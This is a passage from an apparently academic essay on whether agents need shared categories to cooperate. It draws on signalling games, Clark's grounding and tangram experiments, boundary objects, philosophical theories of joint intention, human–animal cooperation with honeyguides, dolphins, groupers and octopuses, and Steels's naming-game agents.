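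For A and B the learning would probably be slower, since A is rewarded on hard items whatever it does. Success is not certain in more complicated games. Huttegger (2007) shows that evolution can also lead to partial communication, in which the signals distinguish only some of the states. He adds that these arrangements, unlike perfect communication, are unstable when strategies drift at random in ways that don't affect success.

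### What the division of labour requires

From the start, A and B dealt with the same item at the same time, could both tell a buzz from silence, and both gained when the sorting went well. It's easy to overlook how much their cooperation depended on these shared conditions.

In a variant of the task, B has two equally soft items in front of it, one red and one green, and has to pick the red one. A sees both and buzzes because something red is there. The buzz doesn't indicate which item is red, so B will be right half the time. B does worse here because the two agents have no way to single out the same item. Lacking the category "red" doesn't explain the difference, since B also lacked it when it was getting everything right. If A buzzes only when B's hand is on the red item, B will pick correctly every time without knowing anything about colour.

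So what agents have to share depends on how they divide the work. As long as A reports the colour of one item at a time, B needs no colour category. If A leaves, B must acquire one, or a substitute, to do better than 75%. If B has to choose between items, A and B need a common way to pick one out, by touch, position or timing. Together, the distinctions the two agents draw must also separate the items that need different treatment. If A could tell only light items from dark ones, and red and green items were equally likely to be light, no signal from A would help B.

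A and B now both distinguish the items that get a buzz from those that don't, so a defender of the same-categories reading can object that they share a new category. But they still don't group the items alike. A treats a red hard item like a red soft one, since it buzzes for both, while B treats a red hard item like a green hard one, since both go in bin 2. They share a grouping of signals. Even if we count this as a shared category of items, A and B acquired it by working together, and the same-categories reading requires them to have it beforehand. The only grouping they needed beforehand was buzz and silence, and any other pair of signals that A could produce and B could detect would have worked.

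It is unclear which category the buzz would stand for. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) distinguish two ways to say what a signal means. One is by how the signal changes probabilities. The buzz raises the chance that the item is red from 50% to 100%, and the chance that it belongs in bin 1 from 25% to 50%. The other is by which consequences of acting on the signal keep the practice going. For the buzz, the relevant consequence is presumably that red soft items end up in bin 1. An observer could translate the buzz as "red" or as "bin 1 if it's soft". Quine's linguist would have trouble choosing between these translations, but A and B can sort perfectly without anyone choosing.

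This example refutes the same-categories reading for coordinated action towards one outcome, at least if A and B count as cooperating when they have a common interest but may not know it. It doesn't refute that reading for joint action, because A and B might not represent the goal at all, and to do so each would need some notion of correct sorting. The example also has a fixed set of items and a fixed rule, and a buzz code for red and green wouldn't cover a blue item added later.

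### Common ground

People in conversation rely on what they think the others know, whereas A can buzz at the right moments without knowing anything about B. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave an account of this reliance in "Assertion" (1978). The common ground of a conversation is what the participants take one another to accept for its purposes. An assertion is a proposal to add something to the common ground, and if nobody objects, later speakers can take the addition for granted. Participants can accept something in this sense without believing it. Two party guests who both suspect that a man is a waiter can still call him "the ambassador" and understand each other.

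Two people with different categories can accept a description for the length of a conversation without giving up their own views of the thing described. But they still need some way to tell whether something one of them adds has become common ground. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call the way people do this *grounding*. In their example, Alan tells Barbara about "my dogs" and means his feet. To coordinate on content, they must reach the mutual belief that he is talking about his feet. They must also coordinate on process, so he tries to speak when she is attending, and she lets him know that she is.

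Later work by Clark and Krych (2004) separates four levels at which this can go wrong. Barbara has to notice that Alan is speaking, identify his words, understand what he means by them, and take up whatever he is proposing. She could manage the first two and still look round for a pair of spaniels. Different categories cause trouble mainly in understanding what someone means, and she can often repair it by asking "What dogs?" (How far language models ask such questions is a subject of current research.)

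### Naming shapes that have no names

Clark had already studied how people arrive at a common description when they don't start with one. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, used tangrams, silhouettes made by arranging seven geometric pieces. Eight pairs of students took part. The two students in each pair sat at separate tables with an opaque screen between them, and each had cards with the same 12 figures. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order, in two rows of six, and had to get the other, the matcher, to reproduce that order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time, in about 25 minutes.

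On the first trial, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth trial this had become "the ice skater". Across all pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The simplest exchange, in which the director names a figure and the matcher says "okay", accounted for 18% of placements on the first trial and 84% on the last. The error rate was 2%. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) reports that one pair went from 54 words for a figure on its first trial to four on its sixth, and lists several other studies with the same pattern.

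Matchers also did much of this work. They asked for more detail, suggested additions ("kind of standing up?") and sometimes rejected the director's description and offered their own. One matcher replaced a laborious description of someone carrying something like an upside-down hat with "the guy that's pointing to the left", which the director used on the next trial.

The director needs to say less as fewer cards remain, but this doesn't explain why descriptions got shorter from one trial to the next. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment, descriptions got shorter by 4.6 words with each position in the order on the first trial, but by only 0.4 words on the sixth, even though the number of remaining cards fell in the same way. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite earlier work by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, who found that people shorten their descriptions less when they speak into a tape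 recorder. Having a partner who can answer therefore seems to matter, and practice at describing the figures is not the whole explanation.

The students came to see one figure as an ice skater by doing the task together, and few of them could have had such a category for that shape beforehand. This is evidence that cooperation can produce shared categories. But the students already had a lot in common. They spoke English, knew what skaters look like, and saw the same 12 separate shapes. Having human bodies may also have helped, since they described many of the figures as people in various postures. Only 17 of the 576 placements involved no comparison with a familiar thing. An agent that had never seen a skater, or had no limbs, could still have used purely geometric descriptions, such as a diamond on top of a square. Some directors tried such descriptions, which tended to list a figure's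 parts without describing how it looked as a whole.

Some pairs never settled on a description that suited both partners. One pair used the phrase "your monk and my machine-gun" for a figure that one partner saw as a monk and the other as a gun. They knew they classified it differently, and they could still put it in the right place. The partners stated the difference themselves, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on their success. It is a small case, and they did agree on which figure they were talking about, as A and B must agree on which item B is holding, but they didn't need to agree on what the figure looked like.

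Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that people in conversation try to establish that they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Someone who asks for an address in order to visit will set this criterion higher than someone making small talk. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs admit that their experiment doesn't bear directly on this part of their theory, because everyone in it had the same reason to be careful.

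### Conceptual pacts

A description that worked once tends to stay in use. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark, in "Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation" (1996), argue that when two people settle on a name, they make a temporary agreement, or *conceptual pact*, about how to conceive of the thing. In their experiments, partners again matched cards, but with pictures of everyday objects. When a set included several kinds of shoe, the director might call one "the loafer". Later, when it was the only shoe, directors often still said "the loafer", although "the shoe" would have been enough. They were more likely to switch to "the shoe" with a new partner.

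Directors adjusted to a new partner, which suggests that the name was partly specific to the pair, since habit alone would have led them to say "loafer" to everybody. It also means that people can group things differently with different partners without their own categories changing much. They already knew that a loafer is a shoe, and the pact settled which of two familiar descriptions they would use, so it is weaker evidence for new categories than the tangram experiment.

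*Emergence of compositional abstractions in human collaborative assembly* (2020) provides stronger evidence. In each pair, an Architect saw a scene of two towers, each made of four domino-shaped blocks, and had to tell a Builder how to reproduce it. At first, Architects described individual blocks, with phrases such as "two blocks placed horizontally". After some repetitions, they used expressions such as "upside down u" and "long C" for a whole tower. The partners started with blocks as their common units and ended with larger ones, which they could then use to describe the rest of the scene.

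### The museum and its collectors

Partners in these experiments had the same goal and a session in which to work out their differences, but large organisations often have neither. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist, founded it in 1908 and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director. He needed help from university administrators, amateur collectors and hired field workers. *Boundary Objects*, a short account of the study, adds the trappers who supplied specimens and notes that each group had its own concerns. Grinnell valued a dead mouse as evidence of how an environment shapes a species, while a trapper might have valued it for the money it would bring.

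Star and Griesemer conclude that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation nor for the successful conduct of work." They explain the museum's success partly by *boundary objects*, which are flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs but stable enough for all the groups to recognise. These objects are loosely structured when groups share them, and each group makes that structure more definite for its own purposes.

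They distinguish four types. A repository, such as the museum's collection, is a store from which different people can take what they need. An ideal type, such as the general description of a species, is vague enough to fit many local cases. Objects with coincident boundaries have the same outline but different contents. The amateurs' maps of California, for instance, showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps of the state showed ecological zones. With standardised forms, such as the ones collectors filled in, people who work far apart record the same things.

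These people still shared a good deal. Star and Griesemer list objects that interested all the groups, including species and subspecies of birds and mammals, the terrain of California and the animals' habitats. Everyone involved could presumably tell a bird from a mammal, read a date and find a place on a map. Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to its standard methods as well as to the boundary objects. Grinnell wrote elaborate rules for collecting, preserving and describing specimens, which an amateur could follow without knowing much about taxonomy. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, a later reflection on the concept, Star complains that many users of the term have concentrated on its flexibility and neglected the other two parts of the original idea. These are the way people organise information and work, and the movement back and forth between the loose common version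 of an object and the definite local ones.

People can also lack consensus and still share the same categories. A trapper and a zoologist can disagree completely about why a mouse is worth having and still agree on which animals are mice. Star and Griesemer show clearly that the groups had different purposes. They show less clearly how differently the groups classified the animals, partly because, as they acknowledge, they tell the story mostly from the director's and sponsor's points of view.

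Still, the arrangement could have coped with such differences. Grinnell considered it essential to distinguish subspecies, and many collectors must have lumped some of these together. As long as a collector wrote down where each animal came from, the museum could separate the subspecies later. Like the buzz for B, the label gave Grinnell a fact that he needed and couldn't observe for himself. But somebody had to decide what the label should record, and collectors had to preserve the parts of the animal that Grinnell would need, whether or not they saw the point. If a trapper threw away the skull because buyers paid only for fur, the museum couldn't learn its shape from the label.

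## Shared intentions, simpler joint action and cooperation between species, 1990 to 2024

The trappers who supplied the museum in Berkeley only had to follow Grinnell's rules, so they could help him without intending to do anything together. Since 1990, philosophers have tried to say what is different when people intentionally act together, and their accounts vary widely in how much the people must have in common. The philosophers mostly had adults in mind, who can talk about their plans. Psychologists have asked whether young children and chimpanzees could meet the same requirements. Biologists have described animals that cooperate with species very unlike their own, and these cases test the similar-body reading most directly.

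### What Searle, Gilbert and Bratman require

In "Collective Intentions and Actions" (1990), John Searle compares two groups of business school graduates. Everyone in one group believes that getting rich is the best way to help humanity, intends to do so, and knows that the others believe and intend the same. The other group makes a pact to help humanity by getting rich. The two groups may behave identically, but Searle holds that only those who made the pact have a collective intention. Stephen Butterfill's lecture *Joint Action* quotes Searle's general point that people can have the same goal and mutual beliefs about it "without there being necessarily any cooperation among the members".

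Searle concludes that people who act together have a special kind of intention, a *we-intention*, which cannot be reduced to individual intentions plus beliefs about others. Each we-intention is in one person's mind, and Searle accepts that someone could have one while being wrong about whether anyone else is taking part. His account therefore requires little sharing. Each agent needs its own we-intention and must regard the other as a possible partner, but this leaves open how closely the two we-intentions have to correspond.

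In "Walking Together" (1990), Margaret Gilbert points out that if two people are walking together and one strides off ahead, the other is entitled to object. She explains this by a *joint commitment*, which people create when each openly shows readiness to be bound together with the other and both know it. On her view, two people can be jointly committed to climbing a hill even if each has privately decided to turn back halfway, so their own plans can differ a good deal. But both have to understand what it is to owe somebody an action and agree at least roughly on which actions the commitment covers.

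Michael Bratman tries to manage with ordinary intentions. According to Butterfill and Sebanz (2011), in *Joint Action: What Is Shared?*, he argues that these can make up a shared intention if their contents interlock in the right way. His 1993 version says that you and I share an intention to do J, such as clearing the table, if three conditions hold:

1. I intend that we J, and you intend that we J.
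2. I intend that we J because of, and in line with, both of those intentions and subplans of ours that mesh. You intend the same.
3. Conditions 1 and 2 are common knowledge between us.

The second condition requires each of us to intend that J come about partly through the other's intention. In "Shared Cooperative Activity" (1992), Bratman imagines someone who intends that the two of you go to New York by putting you in the boot of a car, which bypasses your intention. The condition doesn't rule out all coercion, though. As the lecture *Joint Action* points out, two people can meet it while walking together at gunpoint, if the guns sustain their intentions to walk together. Two people's subplans mesh if there is some way of doing J that would carry out both. For example, your plan to clear the glasses first meshes with my plan to use the big tray, although they are about different things.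 Our subplans wouldn't mesh if you planned to wash everything by hand and I planned to put everything in the dishwasher.

In his 1992 paper, Bratman argues that to cooperate, people must be ready to help each other as well as share an intention. Two singers who share an intention to sing a duet, but would each let the other fail after a missed note, are not cooperating in his sense. Searle, by contrast, holds that a we-intention already implies cooperation. According to the lecture, the dispute is hard to settle because philosophers tend to introduce joint action through examples such as painting a house together, and people's intuitions differ about cases like the singers.

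### Whether both must describe the activity in the same way

Bratman's conditions use the same letter, J, for what I intend and what you intend, so it's easy to overlook that we might think of the activity differently. Suppose two people are on an island. One intends that they walk to its highest point, and the other intends that they walk to the lighthouse, which stands at that point. They can set off together, wait for each other along the way and arrive at the same time.

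Butterfill and Sebanz describe a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Smith that bears on such cases. Stan and Ollie are carrying a piano home. Smith thinks they intend to play their parts if each has an intention and, necessarily, both intentions are satisfied if and only if they carry the piano home together. They don't have to use the same words. But the walkers don't meet Smith's condition, because the lighthouse could have stood on a lower hill.

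The walkers could still meet Bratman's conditions if both accept some description, such as "walk up there", and each puts the rest into a subplan. One walker's subplan can mention the lighthouse and the other's the view. The shared description is rather like a boundary object, which is loosely defined in common use and more definite for each user. If the walkers learn on the way that the lighthouse is down by the harbour, their two descriptions no longer fit the same walk, and they will have to talk.

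The household robot and its owner are in this position when they come to the cracked cup. Both were clearing the table while they dealt with plates. But the owner counts the table as cleared only if the cup, a keepsake, is safe, and the robot only if the cup is in the bin. So Bratman's account does require the agents to share one category. They must agree on which situations count as having done J, at least among those likely to come up. They don't need to share this category beforehand, because they can settle what J is while planning, and they can disagree about anything that doesn't affect whether J is done.

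### Children, chimpanzees and the understanding of minds

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who has worked with both children and apes, thinks people cooperate as they do because of an ability that develops early and that other apes largely lack. He calls it *shared intentionality*. Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy, in a 2003 paper quoted by Butterfill and Sebanz, describe it as understanding others as intentional agents with a perspective on the world that one can follow, direct and share. They think it lies behind the cooperative activities that appear around a child's first birthday. On this account, partners must share a goal and attend to things together, and each must understand that the other has a perspective, but their perspectives don't have to be the same.

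Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, looked for signs of this ability. Children aged 18 to 24 months and three young chimpanzees each did four activities with an adult human. Some were practical problems that took two partners to solve, and others were games played for their own sake, such as bouncing a block on a small trampoline that both partners held. At a set moment in each activity, the adult stopped taking part. Every child communicated with the adult at least once to try to get him to start again, but no chimpanzee did. The chimpanzees also took no interest in the games.

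Warneken and colleagues interpret the results as evidence for a uniquely human form of cooperation, although they say only that the children were "perhaps" trying to restore a shared goal. A child might instead want the block to bounce and have noticed that it bounces when the adult joins in. The psychologist Celia Brownell, whose work Butterfill and Sebanz discuss, thinks early joint action may require only an understanding of how other people's actions relate to one's own goals.

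Three chimpanzees are also a very small sample, and later work with more apes gave a different result. Evan MacLean and Brian Hare, in "Spontaneous Triadic Engagement in Bonobos and Chimpanzees" (2013), found that apes passed a ball back and forth with a human and tried to restart the game when it stopped. With a partner of their own species, they preferred to play with the object alone. We would expect the reverse if joint play depended mainly on having similar bodies.

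Tomasello and others think that doing things with adults helps children come to understand minds. In "Joint Action and Development" (2012), Butterfill argues that joint action couldn't do this if it always required a shared intention of Bratman's kind. To stack blocks with her father, a girl would have to intend that they stack them by way of his intention as well as hers, and know that he knows this. A girl who could do that would already understand a good deal about intentions and knowledge, so stacking blocks could hardly be how she came to understand them.

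Bratman can reply that his conditions are sufficient for a shared intention, and that children may share intentions in some simpler way. Butterfill answers that, on Bratman's account, the functions of shared intentions include coordinating people's planning, and that agents who coordinate their plans need some grasp of each other's plans. Alternatively, joint action might improve an understanding that children already have in part. This would avoid the circle, but joint action could not then explain how the understanding begins.

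### Shared goals and a minimal architecture

Butterfill looks instead for kinds of joint action that require less. The lecture *Joint Action* begins with the goals of actions and leaves aside at first what the agents think. Ayesha holds up a glass while Beatrice pours. Filling the glass is a *collective goal* of their actions, meaning that the actions are directed to it, and not just in the sense that each is directed to it separately. For an outcome to be a collective goal, it is enough that the actions are coordinated and that this type of coordination normally makes the outcome more likely. The coordination need not be psychological. If two people lift a block by pulling on ropes that run through the same pulleys, the ropes coordinate their efforts, and the lecture suggests that scent signals may do the same for ants. Butterfill grants that collective goals are too common to define joint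 action, but they are a useful test for the second grade of cooperation, coordinated action towards one outcome.

His 2012 paper describes a more demanding notion, the *shared goal*. Roughly, two agents share a goal if each acts towards it, wants and expects the other to do so too, and wants and expects it to result from both their actions. To meet these conditions, an agent must be able to tell what outcome another's behaviour is aimed at. It needs no concept of intention or belief, and the goal doesn't have to be common knowledge. Because both agents must pick out the same outcome, this account supports a limited version of the same-categories reading for joint action.

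"A Minimal Architecture for Joint Action" (2010), by Cordula Vesper, Butterfill, Günther Knoblich and Natalie Sebanz, is about how agents coordinate their actions from moment to moment. At a minimum, each agent represents its own task and represents the goal as something it won't achieve alone. Vesper and colleagues write this as "ME + X", where the agent may know very little about X. The agent also monitors progress, predicts what will happen next, and can make itself easier to coordinate with. For example, when two people carry a sofa downstairs, the one in front may take slow, even steps so that the other can anticipate them.

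A person carrying a sofa with a machine could meet these requirements without knowing how the machine divides up the task. The person would still need to know where the sofa was going, and both would have to respond to some of the same events, such as the sofa tilting. People often do more than the minimum. Butterfill and Sebanz report considerable evidence that people represent a partner's task in ways that partly resemble how they represent their own, but add that it is not yet clear how this helps them coordinate.

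### Honeyguides and honey-hunters

In parts of Africa, people find wild bees' nests with the help of a bird, the greater honeyguide. The bird attracts their attention with a chattering call and leads them to a nest. The people subdue the bees with smoke and open the nest with axes, which the bird couldn't do. They want honey, and the bird eats the wax they leave.

Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique call honeyguides with a trill followed by a grunt. In *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016) tested whether the birds respond to this call or to any sign of people. According to BBC News' *Wild birds 'come when called' to help hunt honey*, Spottiswoode went on 72 walks of 15 minutes each with two Yao hunters. They played recordings of the call on some walks and other sounds, such as hunters shouting their own names, on the rest. With the call,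 the chance that a honeyguide would guide them rose from about 33% to 66%, and the overall chance of finding a nest this way rose from 17% to 54%. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 72 walks, but the difference is large.

The Yao call is arbitrary, since Hadza hunters in Tanzania use a melodic whistle for the same purpose. The University of Cambridge's *Successful honey-hunters know how to communicate with wild birds* describes a later experiment in which honeyguides in Tanzania were over three times as likely to cooperate with people who gave the Hadza whistle as with people who gave the Yao call. Honeyguides in Mozambique were almost twice as likely to respond to the Yao call as to the whistle. Spottiswoode and Wood (2023), in *Culturally-determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, found that differences in how well the sounds carry did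 not explain this, and concluded that the birds probably learn the local signal. Like Paul Revere's lanterns, the call works as a conventional signal, though the birds presumably don't know what the hunters know.

Once the bird is leading the way, the hunters' signals need not be specific to honeyguides. *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* reports that 74 of 77 hunters who use honeyguides make sounds to keep the bird's attention as they follow it. Nearly all of these hunters whistle, and half of those who whistle said they use the same whistles with their livestock.

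The two partners also differ about which nests are worth having. Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025), in *To Bees or Not to Bees*, note that Yao hunters sometimes follow a honeyguide to a nest but decide not to harvest it, and then they don't reward the bird. This evidence doesn't depend on whether the partnership succeeds, so it counts against the same-categories reading. But both partners single out bees' nests, and a defender of that reading can insist that this is the relevant category.

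Even that category is not completely reliable. In 2018, birds led people to a definite destination 108 times. Three of these trips ended at a snake and one at a dead mammal. The birds behaved as they do when they lead people to bees. Several African peoples say that honeyguides lead hunters to such animals to punish them for failing to reward the birds. Lloyd-Jones and colleagues found no sign that it happened more often after a bird went unrewarded, although they could check only 11 hunts. They think the birds misremember where the nests are. They also suggest that the belief in punishment may benefit honeyguides by encouraging hunters to leave wax. If they are right, people's misunderstanding of the birds helps to keep the cooperation going.

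### Dolphins and fishers

Wild bottlenose dolphins at Laguna in southern Brazil herd schools of mullet towards people who stand at the water's edge with nets. The water is too murky for the fishers to see the fish, so they wait for a dolphin to dive suddenly with its back arched, or to slap the water with its head or tail, and then cast their nets.

Machado, Daura-Jorge and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability*, analysed 14 days of observations from 2018. Fishers followed a dolphin's cue properly in 280 of 500 casting events, and caught about 86% of the 1,921 mullet in those events. The team also counted the mullet by sonar, in case dolphins and fishers simply met when fish were plentiful. Synchrony with the dolphins affected the catch 2.44 times as strongly as mullet abundance did. The study was observational, not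 experimental, but it makes it much less likely that plentiful fish alone explain the larger catches.

The benefit to the dolphins is less certain. Machado and colleagues did not measure how many fish the dolphins caught. They cite earlier findings from Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge (2023), in *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism*, that when dolphins and fishers act in synchrony, dolphins are almost three times as likely to hunt actively underwater and fishers are 17 times as likely to catch something. *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales* warns that the relationship may become one-sided, or turn into theft, when synchrony is low or fish are scarce.

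Some dolphins in this small population never work with the fishers, though they have the same kind of body and feed in the same waters as the dolphins that do. A dolphin's body and its need for fish are therefore not enough to explain the partnership. The cooperative dolphins have presumably also learned a habit of working with the fishers.

### Groupers and moray eels

Groupers hunt in open water by day, and giant moray eels hunt by night in the crevices of coral reefs. A small fish can hide from a grouper in the coral and escape a moray by swimming into the open, but neither place is safe when both predators hunt together.

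Bshary, Hohner and colleagues (2006), in *Interspecific Communicative and Coordinated Hunting between Groupers and Giant Moray Eels*, followed 14 groupers in the Red Sea for about 400 hours. A grouper would swim up to a resting moray and shake its head rapidly a few centimetres away. The two went hunting together after 70 of the 120 visits with this signal (58%) and 11 of the 38 without it (29%). The observers didn't control when groupers signalled, so other differences between the visits may explain part of the gap. But they fed six groupers at the start of a session, and none signalled to a moray in the next two hours, though all six did on other days.

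Groupers caught about 0.19 fish an hour with a moray nearby and 0.04 without one. The morays caught five fish in roughly 14 hours of moving with groupers, and the observers never saw a moray hunt successfully on its own by day. Each fish hunts as it would alone, and whichever catches the prey swallows it whole, so there is nothing left to fight over. Bshary and colleagues think simple learning could produce all this, if a moray comes to associate a grouper's shaking head with food. Other pairs may have learned the same thing, since *Dynamic color change in the grouper Variola louti during interspecific interactions* describes another grouper species hunting with two previously unreported partners.

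### Octopuses and fish

An octopus and a fish are much less alike than a grouper and a moray. The octopus and fish lineages separated about 550 million years ago. The day octopus usually forages without others of its own kind, so it is unlikely to have learned to cooperate with them first. Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues filmed 13 hunts in which an octopus hunted with several species of fish, and tracked all the animals in three dimensions to see whose movements the others followed (*Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups*, 2024). Goatfish did most of the exploring and drew others to a new place most often. The octopus set off less often, but the others were more likely to follow when it did. If it stayed put, the fish tended to turn back.

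To catch hidden prey, an octopus spreads the web between its arms over a rock or coral. An octopus hunting alone did this about 7.6 times in 100 seconds, for less than five seconds each time. In groups with blue goatfish, it did so about 2.4 times, for nearly 14 seconds each time. Sampaio and colleagues couldn't count what the octopuses ate. But when they put out empty and baited structures, octopuses covered the baited ones for longer, so longer coverings probably mean more captures. In about 95% of cases, the octopus covered a structure that a fish had already attacked. The octopus can apparently use a goatfish's attack as a sign of food without having the goatfish's means of finding it, as B used A's buzz in the sorting task without being able to see colour.

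Blacktip groupers, which ambush their prey, contributed little to these groups and brought octopuses little or no benefit. Octopuses sometimes drove fish away by striking them with an arm, most often blacktips.

### Whether the partners are similar after all

A defender of the similar-body reading can reply that these partners are more alike than they look. They all need food, and in most of the pairs both partners eat some of the same prey. They are in the same place at the same time, and their signals have come to fit each other over a long history. People and honeyguides may have cooperated for hundreds of thousands of years, according to *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation*.

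The partners do need most of these things, but few of them are similarities between bodies. Even A and B had to be in the same place. A shared diet gives an octopus and a goatfish the same food to look for, but a honeyguide and a hunter want different parts of the nest, so they don't compete for it. In several of these cases the partners gain from each other because their bodies differ, whereas a second grouper would be no better than the first at getting into a crevice.

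History explains how a link between two species arose, but it need not have made them more alike. A honeyguide that has learned the Hadza whistle still can't handle an axe. This fits Maturana's account of structural coupling, in which a history of interaction can lead unlike organisms to respond reliably to each other. It also supports the workable-mapping reading, though evolution or learning has to supply the mapping if no designer does. A bird and a hunter with no such history might not be able to cooperate when they first met.

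The defender can retreat to a weaker requirement, that both partners must be living things with needs. The animal cases can't test this, since all the partners are alive. But the defender then gives up the requirement that partners have similar bodies, and most of the requirement that they have similar organisation, at least for the level of cooperation these animals reach.

All four partnerships reach the second grade, coordinated action towards one outcome. Each passes the test for a collective goal because the partners coordinate their actions, and this makes it more likely that one of them opens a nest or catches a fish. Groupers and morays are a borderline case. Only one of them can eat any particular fish, so their goals are compatible over many hunts but not always within a single hunt. The blacktips don't reach even the lowest grade when they benefit from the octopus's efforts and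 give it nothing in return.

It is much harder to show that any of these animals reach the third grade, in which both partners represent the goal. The people certainly represent it, but their animal partners must too. When a moray stays in a crevice during a hunt, groupers often shake their heads again to re-engage it. All the children tried to re-engage their partners too, but none of the three chimpanzees did. If this behaviour proved that the children had a shared goal, it would be hard to deny that the groupers had one, so it seems safer to conclude that it doesn't prove a shared goal in either case. Better evidence would be a partner that adapts to what the other can contribute, such as a honeyguide that behaved differently towards a hunter who had forgotten his axe.

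None of the cases gives good evidence of the fourth grade, which adds commitments. An octopus that strikes a blacktip penalizes it for contributing nothing, but the blacktip never agreed to contribute. The commitments at Laguna are among the fishers. *Physiological synchrony among human fishers during collective hunting with wild dolphins* describes an informal rule that a fisher who catches something with a dolphin's help must give up his place if others are waiting. The dolphins have no part in this rule, and a dolphin that swims off mid-hunt has not broken any agreement.

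## Robots and networks that negotiate names, 1995 to 2026

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have studied artificial agents that start with no words, and often no categories, and have to settle on names for what they see. The agents are programs, some of which control a camera or a robot. Researchers can read the categories in each agent's memory before and after the agents learn to work together, whereas the categories of animal partners such as honeyguides have to be inferred from behaviour.

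### Discriminating and guessing

Luc Steels, a Belgian computer scientist, based many of the early experiments on two games. An agent plays the *discrimination game* alone. It sees several objects, one of which is the topic, and has to find a category that covers the topic and none of the others. An agent with one category for warm colours and one for cool colours succeeds if the topic is an orange disc among three blue ones. If one of the other discs is red, the agent fails and has to add a category or adjust an existing one.

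The *guessing game* needs a speaker and a hearer that look at the same scene:

1. The speaker picks a topic and plays a discrimination game to find a category that singles it out.
2. The speaker utters the word it associates most strongly with that category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables.
3. The hearer finds the category that it associates most strongly with the word, and points to the object that fits this category best.
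4. If that object is the topic, both agents strengthen the association they used and weaken its competitors. If not, both weaken the association, and the speaker points to the topic.
5. If the hearer doesn't know the word, the speaker points to the topic straight away. The hearer then finds or creates a category that singles out the topic, and links the word to it.

The game resembles Lewis's signalling game, except that the agents form their categories as they play, whereas Lewis fixes the states that need signals in advance. The hearer learns which object the speaker meant, but never which category it used. If the object is both the only red thing and the leftmost thing in the scene, the hearer, much like Quine's linguist, can't tell from that scene whether the word means "red" or "leftmost".

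### The Talking Heads

Steels took these games to the public in 1999. The first run lasted from 27 June to 3 October (Steels, 2015, *The Talking Heads experiment*). At each site, two steerable cameras pointed at geometric figures on a white board. Agents travelled between cities over the internet, and two could play whenever they occupied the cameras at the same site.

Steels, Kaplan and colleagues report in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning* that the agents played 400,000 games in this run and had a shared vocabulary after a few days. The population grew to just under 2,000 agents, which created 8,000 words and 500 concepts. The core vocabulary consisted of about 100 words for concepts such as left, green and large. Visitors to the website could also teach their agents words, so the vocabulary didn't come from the games alone.

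For a long time the word "bozopite" had two meanings among the agents, large in area and large in width. Both usually picked out the same object, so agents could link the word to different categories and still succeed on most scenes. The researchers could verify that the categories differed by inspecting the agents' memories. The agents settled on one meaning only after they had met enough objects that were tall but narrow.

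The agents made categories by dividing a sensory channel, such as brightness or horizontal position, in half, then dividing the halves again where necessary. When Steels and colleagues tried other methods, such as neural networks, the agents' categories differed more and the agents found it harder to agree on words. They conclude that agents need similar sensory channels and conceptual repertoires that are similar "although not necessarily equal". The experiments are good evidence that similarity helps, but weaker evidence that it is necessary, because all the agents had the same kind of sensors. Steels and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had succeeded with significantly different types of agents, though only with very small vocabularies.

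### Colour categories with and without words

The clearest test of whether words make agents' categories more alike is a set of simulations in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language* (Steels and Belpaeme, 2005). The agents saw colours from a set of 1,269 standard chips, usually four at a time. They all had identical perception, based on a standard model of human colour vision, but those that learned started with no colour categories.

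In one simulation, ten agents played only discrimination games. After 1,000 games they could tell the chips apart almost every time, but their categories differed. In another, the agents also played guessing games, and a category that led to successful communication became stronger. Their success at communicating rose to about 90%, short of 100% partly because two agents can disagree about which category a borderline chip belongs to.

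Steels and Belpaeme measured the distance between agents' categories, both within a population and between separate populations. A distance of zero would mean identical categories.

| How the agents got their categories | Distance within a population | Distance between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Each learned alone | 9.2 to 9.8 | 10.1 to 11.3 |
| They inherited them | 0.05 to 0.40 | 3.7 to 6.3 |
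| They learned them together with words | 0.30 to 0.55 | 3.8 to 6.1 |

The measure gives lower values when agents have more categories, so it is safer to compare figures within a row than between rows. The distance *between* populations is much smaller in the bottom row than in the top one, but exchanging words can't be the reason, because those populations had no contact with one another. In the top row, agents are hardly more similar to members of their own population than to outsiders, while in the bottom row they are roughly ten times closer to the agents they talk to than to outsiders.

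The middle row shows that categories can also converge without communication. In that simulation, agents were born with fixed categories, and the half best at telling colours apart survived and left slightly altered copies of themselves. Eventually all the agents in a population descended from the same few ancestors and had nearly the same categories. Evolution took about 20 generations to adjust to new colours, while agents that learned needed only a couple of dozen games.

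Agents might also converge without words if their world had enough structure. Steels and Belpaeme gave some agents colours taken from photographs of landscapes, plants and animals, and others colours from city scenes. In a version with a standard clustering method, these colours roughly halved the differences between agents compared with evenly distributed colours, but considerable differences remained. Categories formed from natural scenes were not much closer to human colour categories than those formed from random colours, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.56 respectively.

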